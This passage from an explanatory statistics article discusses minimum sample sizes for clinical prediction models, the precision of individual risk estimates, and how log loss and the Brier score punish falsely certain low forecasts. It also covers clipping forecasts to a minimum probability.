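|---|---|---|
| Slopes need at most 10% shrinkage | 5,613 | 56 |
| R² as a share of its maximum is overstated by at most 0.05 | 1,868 | 19 |
| Overall risk known to within 5 percentage points | 16 | 0.2 |
| Overall risk known to within 0.2 percentage points | 9,508 | 95 |

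Riley and colleagues generally recommend a margin of error of 5 percentage points when estimating the overall risk. At a base rate of 1%, that requires only 16 people, who would probably have no events. The last row instead uses a margin of one fifth of the base rate, which requires about 95 events for any rare outcome.

A sample that meets these criteria can still give imprecise predictions for individuals. Riley and colleagues' 2025 method targets that precision directly. For their diabetic foot ulcer model, 453 people are enough to meet the criteria, but keeping every 95% interval within 10 percentage points would take 9,126 people, with about 540 events. The table shows the results of their method for the groups with the lowest and highest risk.

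| True risk | 95% interval with 453 people | 95% interval with 9,126 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 1.1% to 4.3% | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| 49% | 28% to 70% | 44% to 54% |

The lowest-risk group meets the 10-point target with 453 people, even though the upper end of its interval is four times the lower end. A target in percentage points is therefore a poor test of whether a prediction near zero is precise.

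For low risks, it makes more sense to measure error as a factor than as a difference. If we estimate a group's risk only from its own outcomes, the standard error of its logit is about one over the square root of its number of events. Estimating a low risk to within a factor of k with 95% confidence then takes about (1.96/log k)² events, which is 8 events for a factor of 2, 23 for a factor of 1.5 and 116 for a factor of 1.2. For a factor of 2, we would need about 8,000 comparable observations if the risk is 1 in 1,000, and about 80 million if it is 1 in 10 million.

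How precise a predicted risk needs to be depends on the decision it informs. If doctors prescribe preventive treatment for foot ulcers at a risk of 6%, Riley and colleagues consider a sample of 453 people adequate, because few patients' intervals put them on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224 people. In December 2025, Riley and colleagues published a version of this approach for outcomes recorded as the time until an event.

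The criteria can also recommend too small a sample when the features predict well. A higher expected R² lowers the required sample size, but strong predictors also make separation more likely. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulations with ten features to look for the sample size that gives a mean calibration slope of at least 0.9 and no more than a 20% chance of a slope below 0.8. The size recommended by the criteria was close to this when the c-statistic was moderate but far too small when it was 0.90. At 0.90, extreme fitted risks were common at the recommended size, even though the software reported normal convergence.

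Many studies do not meet even these minimum criteria. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) found that samples were too small in 73% of the 94 studies it could assess. Testing a finished model on new data can require even more events. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* that a precise test of a heart valve failure model with an event rate of 1.8% requires at least 9,835 people and 177 events, mainly to estimate the calibration slope.

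### What false certainty costs

If an event occurs, the log loss is 16.1 for a forecast of 1 in 10 million and 3.1 for a forecast of 4.5%. The Brier score for a single case cannot exceed 1. The table compares the two scores for a group whose true risk is 4.5%.

| Forecast | Log loss if the event happens | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 16.1 | 0.725 | 0.0450 |
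| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.312 | 0.0449 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.217 | 0.0442 |
| 2.4% | 3.7 | 0.191 | 0.0434 |
| 4.5% | 3.1 | 0.184 | 0.0430 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.204 | 0.0460 |

If the true risk is 5%, a forecast of 1 in 10 million has a very slightly better expected Brier score than a forecast of 10%, but its expected log loss is more than three times as high. Both scores are best on average when the forecast equals the true risk. The Brier score gives equal weight to all decision thresholds between 0 and 1, while log loss gives much more weight to thresholds near the ends. Log loss is therefore more informative when people, such as insurers, will act on the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20.

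Log loss may not expose false certainty until many cases have been observed. Compared with a forecast of 4.5%, a forecast of 1 in 10 million lowers log loss by 0.046 each time the event does not happen and raises it by 13 when it does. One event therefore cancels the reductions from about 283 non-events. If the true risk is 4.5%, a test sample of 20 cases has a 40% chance of containing no events, and the forecast closest to zero then gets the best score.

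### Clipping extreme forecasts

Clipping raises any forecast below a chosen floor to that floor, and lowers any forecast above a chosen ceiling near one to that ceiling. With a floor of 0.1%, the log loss for any event is at most 6.9 units. If the original forecast was right and the true risk is near zero, raising the forecast to 0.1% adds only 0.001 units per case. In the table above, a floor of 1% would cut the expected log loss of the most extreme forecast from 0.725 to 0.217.

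The minimum predicted probability should depend on how many comparable cases support it. Programs that calculate log loss often clip predictions at a value such as 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid an infinite score, but a single case can still add a loss of 34.5. A more defensible minimum for a group of m comparable cases is 0.5/(m + 1), which is Firth's estimate when none of them had the event. This is 2.4% for 20 cases and 0.05% for 1,000.

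Clipping predictions at a minimum value is a crude fix because it does not change the fitted slopes. A forecast of 0.2% that should have been 2% stays at 0.2% if the floor is 0.1%. Clipping also erases the ranking of cases below the floor and raises the average prediction. If 500 of 1,000 cases have forecasts near zero, a floor of 1% adds about five expected events, which is a large error when the true total is ten.
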